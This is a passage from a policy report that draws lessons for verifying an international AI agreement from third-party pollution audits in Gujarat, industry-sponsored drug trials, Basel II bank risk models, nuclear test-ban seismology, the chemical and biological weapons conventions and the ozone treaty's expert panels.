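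The study measured policymakers' beliefs, which can be a poor guide to what governments will sign. The median policymaker gave only an 8 per cent chance that warming would stay below 2°C, yet the Paris Agreement, adopted at the same conference, aims to keep it "well below" that level. Delegates can accept a goal they do not expect to meet, so an assessment body that changed their forecasts would not necessarily change the text they negotiate.

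### Auditors chosen by the plants they audit

Unlike the people who provided information in the studies so far, auditors of polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had a large stake in what they reported. Since 1996 the state has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. Auditors who file false reports can lose their licence. But plants were paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking the measurements properly cost around 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors presumably skipped some of them.

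Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year trial involving 473 plants. They picked about half of the plants at random for a new system and let the rest hire auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
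- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges turned up unannounced to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned more.

Late in the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of those plants to check how accurate audits were under the old system. The auditors had reported 7 per cent of plants over the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, while the engineers found 59 per cent over it. Suspiciously, 73 per cent of the auditors' figures fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers'. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within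 the limit.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more violations at the plants to which the researchers had assigned them, where they were hired, paid and checked differently. The new system is therefore unlikely to have worked by attracting more honest auditors.

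Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. For one common measure of organic waste in water, that is a drop of about 43 milligrams per litre, at plants that averaged 191 against a legal limit of 30. A drop of that size would still leave the average well above the limit. This helps to explain why the share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, an increase that could be due to chance. The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the cuts, and they faced the harshest penalties, which the regulator reserved for extreme violations. The average effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

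Because the researchers chose the plants at random, the trial is strong evidence that the new system caused these changes, but it does not show which of the four parts caused them. There are hints that rewards and rechecks each mattered. Auditors' readings jumped when the accuracy payments began, and auditors who had recently faced a recheck became more accurate even at plants under the old system. But neither comparison was random. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Without rechecks, a plant can bribe an auditor it did not choose, and if plants still choose their auditors, an auditor gains from a reputation for leniency despite the rechecks. An AI agreement that borrowed only the central fund therefore could not count on a fall in misreporting close to 80 per cent.

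Rechecking worked in Gujarat because two competent teams with the same equipment should get similar readings from the same chimney. AI evaluation methods are less settled, and two teams can get different results from the same model by wording their questions differently. But a developer can keep an exact copy of the model it tested, so a second team can repeat the test on the same model, whereas smoke can't be measured again once it has dispersed. Rechecking a fifth of a developer's tests therefore seems feasible if the agreement guarantees access to the copy and to the original test conditions.

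Random assignment would be harder to transfer to AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and 34 in the second, but very few organisations may be able to evaluate a frontier model for a particular danger. If there were only two, and both depended on developers for money, choosing between them at random would achieve little. Gujarat also had a regulator with the power to act on what it learned. In the year before the trial, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty. An international agreement would usually leave penalties to governments, and a government might be reluctant to shut down its leading AI company because of an auditor's report.

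### Who pays for medical research

Drug companies often go further than Gujarat's plants and run the studies of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored studies with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 60 of 100 other studies found that a drug worked, about 76 of 100 company-sponsored ones would.

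The usual checks on trial quality did not explain this gap. Company-sponsored studies did as well as the others on random allocation, follow-up and reporting of outcomes, and better on blinding (keeping people from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their own results less often. It seems a company can get a favourable answer without breaking the standard rules of method, perhaps by choosing a weak rival treatment or a convenient dose. An AI developer could similarly choose a weak method for eliciting a model's dangerous abilities, run the test correctly and report that it found none. An inspector who only checked whether the developer followed the procedure would miss the problem.

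Companies may fund trials of products that they already have good reason to think will work, which would explain some of the gap without bias. Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for favourable results and low for favourable conclusions. Its figures on harms come from only four papers and are too imprecise to show a difference in either direction. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of surgery, of which five found a link between sponsorship and positive results and six did not.

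More recent figures show a similar pattern to Cochrane's. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry, compared with 80 per cent of those funded partly by industry. Here too, companies may have chosen to be the sole funders of the trials that looked most likely to succeed.

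Economic models give a sponsor still more choices, because the analyst has to make many assumptions. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* examined studies of whether statins, which lower cholesterol, are worth their price. Every study sponsored by a drug company favoured that company's drug. Cost estimates from sponsored studies were also more likely to fall below $50,000, a common cut-off for value for money. An AI developer that had to forecast whether its next model would cross a threshold would have similar freedom to choose its assumptions.

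Experts' conclusions about published research can vary with their industry ties. In a 1998 study in the medical journal JAMA, Barnes and Bero compared review articles on passive smoking and found that reviewers with ties to the tobacco industry were far more likely than others to conclude that it was harmless. The reviewers had largely the same published studies to draw on, so the disagreement must have come mostly from how they selected and read them. The industry's money may have changed their views, or the industry may have sought out scientists who already doubted the harm. Either way, anyone appointing a panel has reason to ask about its members' ties.

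A study that relies on authors' disclosures can miss undisclosed ties. To address this, *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, which compared reviews of artificially sweetened drinks, repeated its analysis without the reviews that named no funder, since industry might have paid for some of them.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Basel II, an accord that banking supervisors from leading economies published in 2004, is probably the closest test of an international agreement that relies on firms' own measurements. Many governments wrote it into law, although it was not a treaty. It required banks to hold more capital against riskier loans, capital being the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses when borrowers do not repay. The previous accord had sorted loans into a few fixed risk categories, but Basel II let banks estimate risk with their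 own statistical models if their national supervisor approved.

Banks had a reason to make the estimates low. The basic capital requirement was 8 per cent of a loan's value multiplied by a risk weight. For a loan of €1 million with a risk weight of 100 per cent, a bank needed €80,000 of capital. If the bank's model produced a weight of 60 per cent, it needed only €48,000 and could use the other €32,000 to support more lending.

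In *The limits of model-based regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied individual loan records from Germany, where model-based regulation was introduced in stages. They found that banks systematically under-reported risk, and that banks with more to gain under-reported it more. An earlier version of the study (Behn, Haselmann and Vig 2016) put actual default rates 0.5 to 1 percentage points above the banks' predictions.

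The 2014 version of *The limits of model-based regulation* found that loans made under the model-based approach had higher default rates and losses, although their risk weights were significantly lower. The banks also charged more interest on these loans, which suggests they knew about risks they were not reporting to the supervisor.

The banks that adopted the model-based approach were not chosen at random and may have differed from the rest in other ways. The financial crisis would also have made some honest forecasts look too optimistic. But a bad economy does not easily explain why banks with more to gain under-reported more. This pattern and the interest rates together are fairly strong evidence that banks under-reported on purpose. The study covers only one country, so it does not show how banks behaved under other supervisors.

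Basel II also made the banks' bias more harmful. In the Crawford–Sobel model, listeners know that an adviser is biased and discount what it tells them. Under Basel II, an approved model's estimate fed directly into the capital formula, so supervisors had less room to discount it. Large banks gained at the expense of smaller ones, presumably in part because they could better afford to build the models. An AI agreement that relied on elaborate self-assessment might favour the largest developers for the same reason.

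Outsiders had little chance to notice the problem. Thiele notes in *PD Model Backtesting in the Spotlight* that for most of the past two decades, evidence on how well these models worked stayed in banks' internal reports and confidential supervisory channels. Staff at the European Banking Authority published a systematic test of them against regulatory data in April 2026. An AI agreement could avoid some of this delay by requiring developers to publish their predictions and the actual outcomes.

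Comparing a model's predictions with outcomes is much easier for loans than for dangerous AI. Enough borrowers default each year for a supervisor to see whether the predictions were too low, but an AI catastrophe might happen once or never, and a regulator could not wait for one before checking a developer's estimate. Some AI measurements require less judgement, however. Counting the operations in a training run is more like bookkeeping than forecasting defaults. A developer could still falsify the count, but an inspector could check it against the logs.

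Behn, Haselmann and Vig conclude, in a brief for the Cato Institute, that simpler and more transparent rules would do more for financial stability. Basel III, the revision that followed the crisis, instead kept the banks' models and added further complexity. Supervisors had originally turned to models because simple rules did not make capital requirements reflect real differences in risk well enough. AI negotiators face a similar choice. A compute threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, but replacing it with each developer's own estimate of danger would give the developer much more influence over whether the limit applies.

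## Treaty histories: nuclear tests, chemical weapons and biological weapons

The negotiations on nuclear tests, chemical weapons and biological weapons left enough drafts, testimony and reversals to look for cases where a finding changed the words of a treaty. Laboratory games and loan records show how people handle evidence, but not whether it has changed a treaty. We judge influence in each negotiation by the finding's timing, how closely the clause matches it, and whether the clause would probably have been different without it.

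### The network that experts designed in 1958

By the mid-1950s, fallout from nuclear tests in the atmosphere had created public pressure for a ban. In 1957, the United States set off a 1.7-kiloton explosion called Rainier deep enough under Nevada to trap all its radioactive debris. Anyone policing a complete ban would have to distinguish the seismic waves of such tests from those of thousands of earthquakes each year.

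*Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes how little data the first experts had. In April 1958 a panel under the physicist Hans Bethe told the American government that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect explosions of one or two kilotons. The panel's only source of data was the underground nuclear test Rainier. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American tests, announced that instruments had picked up Rainier no more than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres. Experts also mixed technical and political advice. In a 1958 report, which the U.S. State Department has since published, one American working group described a detection system and then called it undesirable to stop testing before that year's series ended.

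In July 1958 Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva for the Conference of Experts. Soviet officials expected a treaty to follow and sent a senior diplomat. The Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible and sent three junior diplomats as observers.

The experts had one accepted way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every distant station should be upward. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so some stations should record a downward first movement. Smaller explosions would require more stations to record that movement clearly. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts and thought existing earthquake stations would be enough for underground tests. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events down to one kiloton would take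 about 650 stations. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. He expected these to identify 90 per cent of events down to five kilotons. Inspectors would have to investigate the unidentified events, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

Both sides recommended a system based on Penney's, but they did not agree on who could order an inspection.

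### How new data undid the agreement

The United States carried out eight more underground explosions in October 1958, in a series called Hardtack II. Only two gave seismic data good enough to evaluate the network. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the network would reach 90 per cent only at about 20 kilotons, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, testified that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like a five-kiloton explosion. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation said that a country violating a test ban could set off a bomb in a huge cavity and shrink the signal by a factor of up to 300.

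According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, considered the new data much more reliable than Rainier's. The Panel on Seismic Improvement, another American group, warned that the sample was still small. It also proposed ways to restore the network's capability without adding manned posts, such as installing 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten. The panel thought that setting off an explosion in a cavity would probably reduce its apparent size only tenfold.

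Romney estimated that 100 to 500 of the confusing earthquakes would occur in the Soviet Union and China, but by the early 1970s seismologists knew that the number was about zero. Richards and Zavales find that he had overestimated how many earthquakes occur, underestimated what a network could detect, and used a formula that overstated the size of the bomb needed to produce a given signal. All three errors made a ban look harder to police. They do not necessarily show that he was biased, because he had very few explosions to learn from.

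Soviet scientists at first refused to consider the data because the seismometers were not the type the conference had specified. Some of their later objections were stronger. Fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded the two useful explosions had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude, and the Americans had averaged in readings from distances where seismic waves are naturally weak. The experts had agreed on a network when they had only one explosion to study, but they could not agree on its capability once they had data from more. A joint working group in late 1959 ended with separate statements by the Soviet, British and American delegations.

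### A limit set by the instruments

In February 1960 the United States proposed to ban only the underground tests that a network could reliably monitor. It set the limit at seismic magnitude 4.75, which its experts thought corresponded to a bomb of about 20 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the limit in March but wanted a moratorium on smaller tests and rejected a fixed quota of inspections.

The limit was set in seismic magnitude, but governments cared about the size of the bomb. Romney's formula for converting between them was *m* = 3.9 + ⅔ log *Y*, where *m* is the magnitude and *Y* the yield in kilotons. It put the limit, magnitude 4.75, at 19 kilotons. Later measurements gave *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* for a typical Nevada test, which puts the limit at about 10 kilotons. For the Soviet Union's main underground test site, in Kazakhstan, the formula was *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, which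 puts it at 2.5 kilotons. The same limit would therefore have held Soviet bombs there to about a quarter of the size of American ones in Nevada.

An early hint of this came in March 1960, when Soviet engineers exploded 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported signals as strong as those of a five-kiloton bomb in Nevada. The claim was roughly right, but Latter said he did not accept it because the Soviets had given no details to confirm it.

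The United States offered to drop the threshold in 1961 and 1962, and the argument narrowed to how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow each year. Kennedy wanted eight to ten, and Khrushchev offered two or three. In July 1963 they settled for a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty had no verification system and left underground tests legal, and six countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades.

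The seismic findings came before the treaty, and the line it drew between banned and permitted tests matches what governments could detect from outside the testing country. There is also some evidence that the findings changed the American position. In April 1959, after the Hardtack results and the cavity theory, Eisenhower offered a ban limited to "policeable" tests in the atmosphere and the ocean, which is close to what the parties signed four years later. But the American military also wanted to keep testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the 1963 treaty only on condition that extensive underground testing continued, and they might have demanded the same exception even if the seismology had been better. By the late 1960s seismologists could identify explosions by comparing waves that travel along the surface with waves that pass through the Earth. Monitoring had reached the standard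 the United States wanted in 1963, yet no comprehensive ban followed for almost thirty years.

### The dispute over Soviet yields

The difference between Nevada and Kazakhstan caused problems again after 1974, when the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Neither ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they would observe the limit. American analysts had to estimate Soviet yields from afar. With the formulas above, a lawful 150-kiloton explosion in Kazakhstan has a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who used the Nevada formula for that magnitude would estimate roughly 470 kilotons, about three times the limit, and report a violation.

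American officials allowed for some difference between the sites, but experts disagreed about how much. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, but many seismologists thought the estimates were still too high. A Soviet denial could not settle the matter, because the Soviet government would also have denied a real violation.

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union ran a Joint Verification Experiment. Each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The teams lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb and measured how fast the shock wave crushed it. This gave them the yield without a seismic formula, so they could compare it with the seismic signal from the same explosion. A new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1990 allowed such on-site measurements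 for larger tests, and the treaty took effect that December.

The experiment preceded the protocol and used the same methods, but the Reagan administration had been pressing for the cable method since 1986, so the experiment probably did more to make the clause acceptable than to shape its content. Improving relations under Gorbachev also help explain both the experiment and the protocol. Still, the experiment let each government replace its estimate of the other's test with a measurement both had taken part in.

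### Twenty years of trials

The monitoring system in the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has a much longer technical history. In July 1976 the UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts on detecting seismic events, according to the group's *Progress Report to the Conference on Disarmament on the Thirty-Second Session* (1991). Governments supplied the members and much of the equipment. Unlike the experts of 1958, the members had years to work and could try out their design.

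In the Group of Scientific Experts' first trial, in 1984, countries mostly exchanged figures taken from their recordings, according to Console in *The GSE Story*. A second trial followed in 1991. The third was in full operation from January 1995, while diplomats were negotiating the treaty. In a 1996 summary, the group described the third trial as a test of concepts that the treaty's own system might use, and said that 60 countries took part.

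The treaty created a technical secretariat to set up an international monitoring system (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty*, 2026). The system's seismic network closely follows the group's design. According to Dahlman's *A Treaty's Testing Times*, the system also has 11 stations that listen for explosions in the oceans, 60 that detect low-frequency sound in the air and 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles. Negotiators modelled these networks on the seismic one. Ringdal (1996) considered seismic monitoring the most developed of the four technologies, largely because of the group's work.

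This is the clearest case of influence in the three histories. The group's network was running before the treaty existed, and without it negotiators would have had to argue over designs that existed only on paper, as they did in 1959. But the group did not bring about the negotiations, which began in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended and almost 18 years after the group started work. A good monitoring system also did not persuade enough governments to ratify the treaty, which has still not taken effect.

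### Chemical weapons: inspections designed with the inspected

In the chemical negotiations, companies that would face inspections helped design them. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for instance, goes into ballpoint ink, and a single chemical step turns it into mustard agent. The 1993 convention therefore sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by danger and commercial use. It also covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, describes the rules for routine inspections.

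| Group | Commercial use | Yearly output at which inspections begin | Notice | Length of visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons agents and final-stage ingredients | Low or none | 10 kg | 24 hours | Agreed for each plant |
| Schedule 2: potential agents and other key ingredients | Low to moderate | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: old agents and other ingredients | High | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
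| Other organic chemicals | High | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

After the First World War, part of the American chemical industry lobbied successfully against ratifying a ban on using chemical weapons. By 1978 its main trade association supported a global ban, because its members no longer made such weapons, feared the public reaction if they opposed a treaty, and preferred to help shape one. The association's president later warned the Senate that the industry could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales if the United States stayed out of the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Business backs the CWC*.

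Governments and companies tested inspections before the negotiators finished the rules. In February 1989, West Germany staged a trial inspection at a multi-purpose plant that made a Schedule 2 chemical, and reported the results to the Conference on Disarmament (1989). The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency published an analysis that covered more than 40 national trials at military and civilian sites and also estimated the size and initial cost of the inspectorate the draft treaty would need. The American trade association ran seven full trials of its own, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry, business support CWC* credits the industry with helping to write the rules on inspections and trade secrets. The International Council of Chemical Associations' *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention* also mentions the industry's contribution to the treaty's confidentiality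 annex.

Those accounts come from supporters of the treaty and from the industry itself, but a change in the draft provides better evidence. Until 1991, the inspection plans focused on plants that made dual-use chemicals, most of them in Western countries. That June, the trade associations proposed random inspections of every plant *capable* of making chemical weapons or their ingredients. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that negotiators responded by widening the inspections considerably, though less than the industry wanted. The American government had first supported the idea, then helped to narrow it because it would have exposed sensitive military sites to routine inspection. Some developing countries also wanted to narrow it to protect their young chemical industries.

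The firms' proposal for more inspection probably both suited them and improved the treaty. Any one plant would have had only a small chance of a visit, and wider inspection would have put foreign competitors under the same burden.

The evidence that industry shaped the schedules is weaker. Writing them required knowing which chemicals companies used and in what quantities, and companies were the obvious source of that information. That makes their influence likely, but it does not show that any chemical or threshold would have been different without them.

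### Biological weapons: 21 measures and no protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification measures. In 1991 its parties asked a group of government experts, usually called VEREX, to examine which measures might work. The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts' *Report* (1993) assessed 21 measures, including declarations, satellite surveillance, interviews, sampling, medical examinations and permanent monitoring instruments. The experts considered how well each measure could distinguish banned from permitted work, what it would cost, and whether it would endanger trade secrets.

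The experts concluded that no single measure could show whether a country was breaking the convention, because much of the same equipment and many of the same microbes serve both medicine and weapons. Some combinations of measures looked better. The experts most often suggested combining declarations with other measures, and among on-site measures they most often chose inspections. The Netherlands and Canada had tried an inspection at a large vaccine plant, and Britain had tried one at a pilot plant for drugs. All three governments reported that inspectors had got access without compromising commercial secrets. The group finally judged that some measures would strengthen the convention, but it left open how to list the dangerous agents and protect companies' information.

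The experts adopted the report by consensus. As the Special Conference of States Parties noted, a majority of the parties then asked for a conference to consider it, which led to talks on a binding protocol. By 2001 the chairman had a 218-page draft that included declarations and visits to declared sites. The draft came after VEREX and broadly matches its findings. It is less clear that the draft would have been different without VEREX, since the negotiators were also copying the chemical convention.

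The American drug industry's association accepted declarations, as well as investigations of suspected violations, but opposed routine visits because of the risk to trade secrets. A badly handled visit by Russian officials to a Pfizer plant in 1994 had made companies more wary of foreign inspectors. The industry also wanted firms to be able to control what inspectors saw. Such controls probably weakened the proposed inspections and so made it easier for critics to call them ineffective.

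On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft protocol. He argued that the United States alone had thousands and perhaps tens of thousands of relevant facilities, and that they changed too often to list (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). He said countries would declare an almost random selection of facilities, inspectors would visit a random sample of those, and most visits would be to countries unlikely to cheat. He also said the protocol would put trade secrets and American work on defences against biological weapons at risk. According to the Acronym Institute, other delegations were shocked that he rejected the idea of a binding protocol as well as the text. The talks collapsed, and the Arms Control Association reports that the United States later demanded that the parties end them for good, against the wishes of most other members.

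Mahley denied that lobbying by drug companies had decided the matter (USINFO, 2001). But another American official, in a briefing published by USINFO, listed the intellectual property of drug and biotechnology firms among the reasons, along with biodefence and export controls. The Christian Science Monitor's *Bio-Pact Feedback* (2001) noted that the Clinton administration had also worried about industrial espionage. The industry's concerns clearly reached the government, but the Pentagon and the CIA had secret biodefence work to protect and could have objected for that reason alone.

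### Why only one of the two negotiations succeeded

In both cases, industry supplied evidence and feared that its secrets would be exposed. The drug and biotechnology associations supported ratifying the chemical convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, so they were not against arms control in general.

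Mahley's explanation was technical. Companies make the direct ingredients of chemical weapons in a limited number of plants for economic reasons, and the corrosive, toxic materials require equipment that inspectors can recognise. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological facility could be diverted to weapons work. The difference is real, and VEREX had found much the same difficulty eight years earlier.

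But VEREX and Mahley also judged the measures by different standards. VEREX asked whether they would increase confidence that countries were complying, while Mahley wanted them to deter a government determined to cheat. The chemical industry's council describes even the chemical convention's routine inspections as a way to build confidence, not to detect violations, so those inspections might also have failed Mahley's standard.

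Chemical and drug companies also had different incentives. Chemical companies could lose exports if their country stayed out of the treaty, so they had a reason to help make inspections workable. Drug companies faced no comparable loss if the protocol failed, and they could protect their secrets by opposing visits. The evidence an AI developer gives may likewise depend on whether it expects to lose more from an agreement or from being left outside one.

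### Did political will decide everything?

A sceptic could argue that governments sign treaties when they want to, and cite experts only to justify refusing. The end of the Cold War and Iraq's use of chemical weapons preceded the chemical convention, and the Cuban missile crisis preceded the 1963 test ban treaty. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) argues that the biological talks would have reached an impasse even if the United States had not rejected the protocol, because some states had wanted all along to weaken the convention. If this is right, better inspection methods would not have saved the protocol.

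The first test-ban talks are the hardest case for the view that political will, rather than technical findings, decides whether a treaty is agreed. Eisenhower, Kennedy, Khrushchev and Macmillan all apparently favoured a complete ban, and Richards and Zavales conclude that doubts about seismic monitoring strongly helped to prevent one. A sceptic can reply that the leaders did not want a ban enough to compromise on a few inspections a year. But Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate, and some senators' support depended partly on whether they thought the Soviet Union could cheat. Technical findings about monitoring could therefore change how much political support a ban had, so it makes little sense to treat political will as a separate cause.

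In these three cases, politics mostly decided whether and when there would be an agreement, and technical work had more influence over what it covered and how it would work. Political will cannot explain the form the treaties took. Governments that merely wanted a chemical weapons ban had no particular reason to extend inspections to ordinary chemical plants, and governments that wanted a test ban in 1996 still needed a design for the monitoring network. Three cases are too few to show that this pattern holds generally.

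### The nuclear precedent for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, and that governments agree less about its dangers than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. Many of the works therefore express doubt that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would work. Hatz argues that even a loose comparison can be useful, because it can supply concepts, help identify approaches that are likely to fail, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

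In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. They expect rivals to react similarly to an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Ding, who studied American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety, found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required a high degree of trust, because each side risked revealing secrets.

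Several of the works compare advanced chips to the uranium and plutonium that nuclear inspectors track. Like those materials, chips are physical objects with few suppliers. But chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and anyone who copies a trained model does not need the chips that trained it. Baker is more hopeful than most. He thinks verifying limits on AI could become no harder than the nuclear problems that inspectors have already solved, if agreements focus on things such as chips and people develop the verification methods early.

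The test-ban record supports the second condition, since seismologists worked out how to identify explosions too late for the 1963 treaty. It also suggests a problem with compute thresholds. A threshold of magnitude 4.75 was easy to draft, but it corresponded to bombs of very different sizes in Nevada and Kazakhstan. The same amount of compute can also produce models of very different capability, depending on the training methods. Negotiators in 1960 could not have known the right conversion for Kazakhstan, because the Soviet Union had not yet tested a nuclear bomb underground. Negotiators of an AI agreement could ask developers on both sides to train models with the same amount of compute and compare the results before setting a threshold.

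## The ozone and climate panels

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 protects the ozone layer, which screens out ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms crops. It began with cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and a freeze on halons, which were used to put out fires. Those first limits were too weak to save the ozone layer, but unlike the seismic threshold of 1960, they came with a procedure for changing them.

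### Assessment written into the treaty

*Article 6* of the Montreal Protocol, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), requires the parties to assess the treaty's controls at least every four years, starting in 1990. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels must report within a year of being convened. In 1992, the parties also asked the technology panel, in *Decision IV/13*, to report each year on progress in replacing ozone-depleting chemicals.

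Article 2 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol* lets governments act on these reports quickly by adjusting the limits on any substance the treaty already lists. They must try for consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both developing and industrial countries. An adjustment takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every party, even those that voted against it.

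Adding a new substance to the Montreal Protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take years. By March 2004 the Protocol had 186 parties, but only 66 had ratified the 1999 amendment, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004).

An AI agreement with a compute threshold could divide changes the same way. Parties could lower the threshold by adjustment as training methods improve, and require ratification only for new kinds of limit. Governments would have to accept that a majority might tighten a limit against their wishes, which would be hard for a country that sees AI as a military technology.

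### From a 50 per cent cut to a ban

CFCs show how the procedure worked. The percentages in the table are cuts from 1986 levels and apply to industrial countries. Developing countries had later deadlines.

| Date | Panel finding or decision | CFC cuts |
|---|---|---|
| September 1987 | Governments adopt the Protocol | 20% from 1993, 50% from 1998 |
| July 1989 | The technology panel reports that a cut of at least 95% by 2000 is feasible | |
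| June 1990 | The parties adjust the limits in London | 50% by 1995, 85% by 1997, 100% by 2000 |
| Late 1991 | The panel reports that countries could end nearly all use between 1995 and 1997 | |
| November 1992 | The parties adjust the limits in Copenhagen | 75% by 1994, 100% by 1996 |

Both times the finding came first and the new limit closely resembled it. But the 1990 decision is weaker evidence of influence than it appears in the table. In May 1989, two months before the panel's report, governments meeting in Helsinki declared that they would end CFC production by 2000. DuPont, the largest producer, had proposed the same date in 1988. The panel seems to have confirmed that a date governments already favoured was practical.

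The panel had more influence on the 1992 decision, since the parties chose a year in the middle of its range. But new measurements of ozone loss had also alarmed the public, and the United States and the European Community had announced earlier deadlines of their own. The alarm probably made governments want to move faster, and they believed four years would be enough because of the panel's work.

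In a later case, the panel's report came after the proposals. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) replaced CFCs in many products and do less damage to ozone. Under the schedule in force in 2004, developing countries had to stabilise HCFC production by 2016 and end consumption by 2040. The adjustment of September 2007 brought the freeze forward to 2013 and added cuts of 10 per cent by 2015, 35 per cent by 2020, 67.5 per cent by 2025 and 97.5 per cent by 2030, according to EIA (2011), a campaign group. Governments must circulate proposed adjustments six months ahead, but TEAP's *Report of the Task Force on HCFC Issues* (2007), the technology panel's study of a faster phase-out, appeared only a month before the decision. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) credits the change to a scientific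 paper by a team under Guus Velders, which showed how much a faster phase-out would help the climate.

### Experts from the firms that used the chemicals

The 1989 technology panel merged with an economics panel in 1990 to form the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). The technology panel's first report was written by 110 experts from 22 countries (UNEP 1989). Most came from industry because the organisers thought companies held most of the knowledge they needed. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the organisers set up separate groups for uses such as refrigeration and solvents, and filled them mainly with people from firms that used the chemicals. They excluded CFC manufacturers until 1990 because negotiators distrusted those firms after years of obstruction.

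Part of the case for including industry experts comes from earlier assessments that had too few of them. In 1979 the RAND Corporation estimated that the United States could reduce its use of CFCs by at most 25 per cent, whatever the cost, and the National Academy of Sciences put the maximum at 50 per cent. Both had surveyed or interviewed companies, and the academy's committee included a few industry experts. Supporters of deeper cuts suspected that the companies were exaggerating the difficulty but did not know enough to prove it. TEAP's experts later reported repeatedly that users could cut further and faster than people had thought, and these judgements usually proved right or slightly too cautious.

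Companies sent good engineers to help regulators restrict their business because they needed substitutes. By 1989 the 50 per cent cut was already law, and many users expected stricter limits. The panel's groups let them work on substitutes with their competitors without breaking antitrust law. Members also had opposing interests, since firms selling substitutes wanted a fast phase-out and users feared one that was too fast. Each side knew enough to catch the other exaggerating, much as in the economic models with two advisers.

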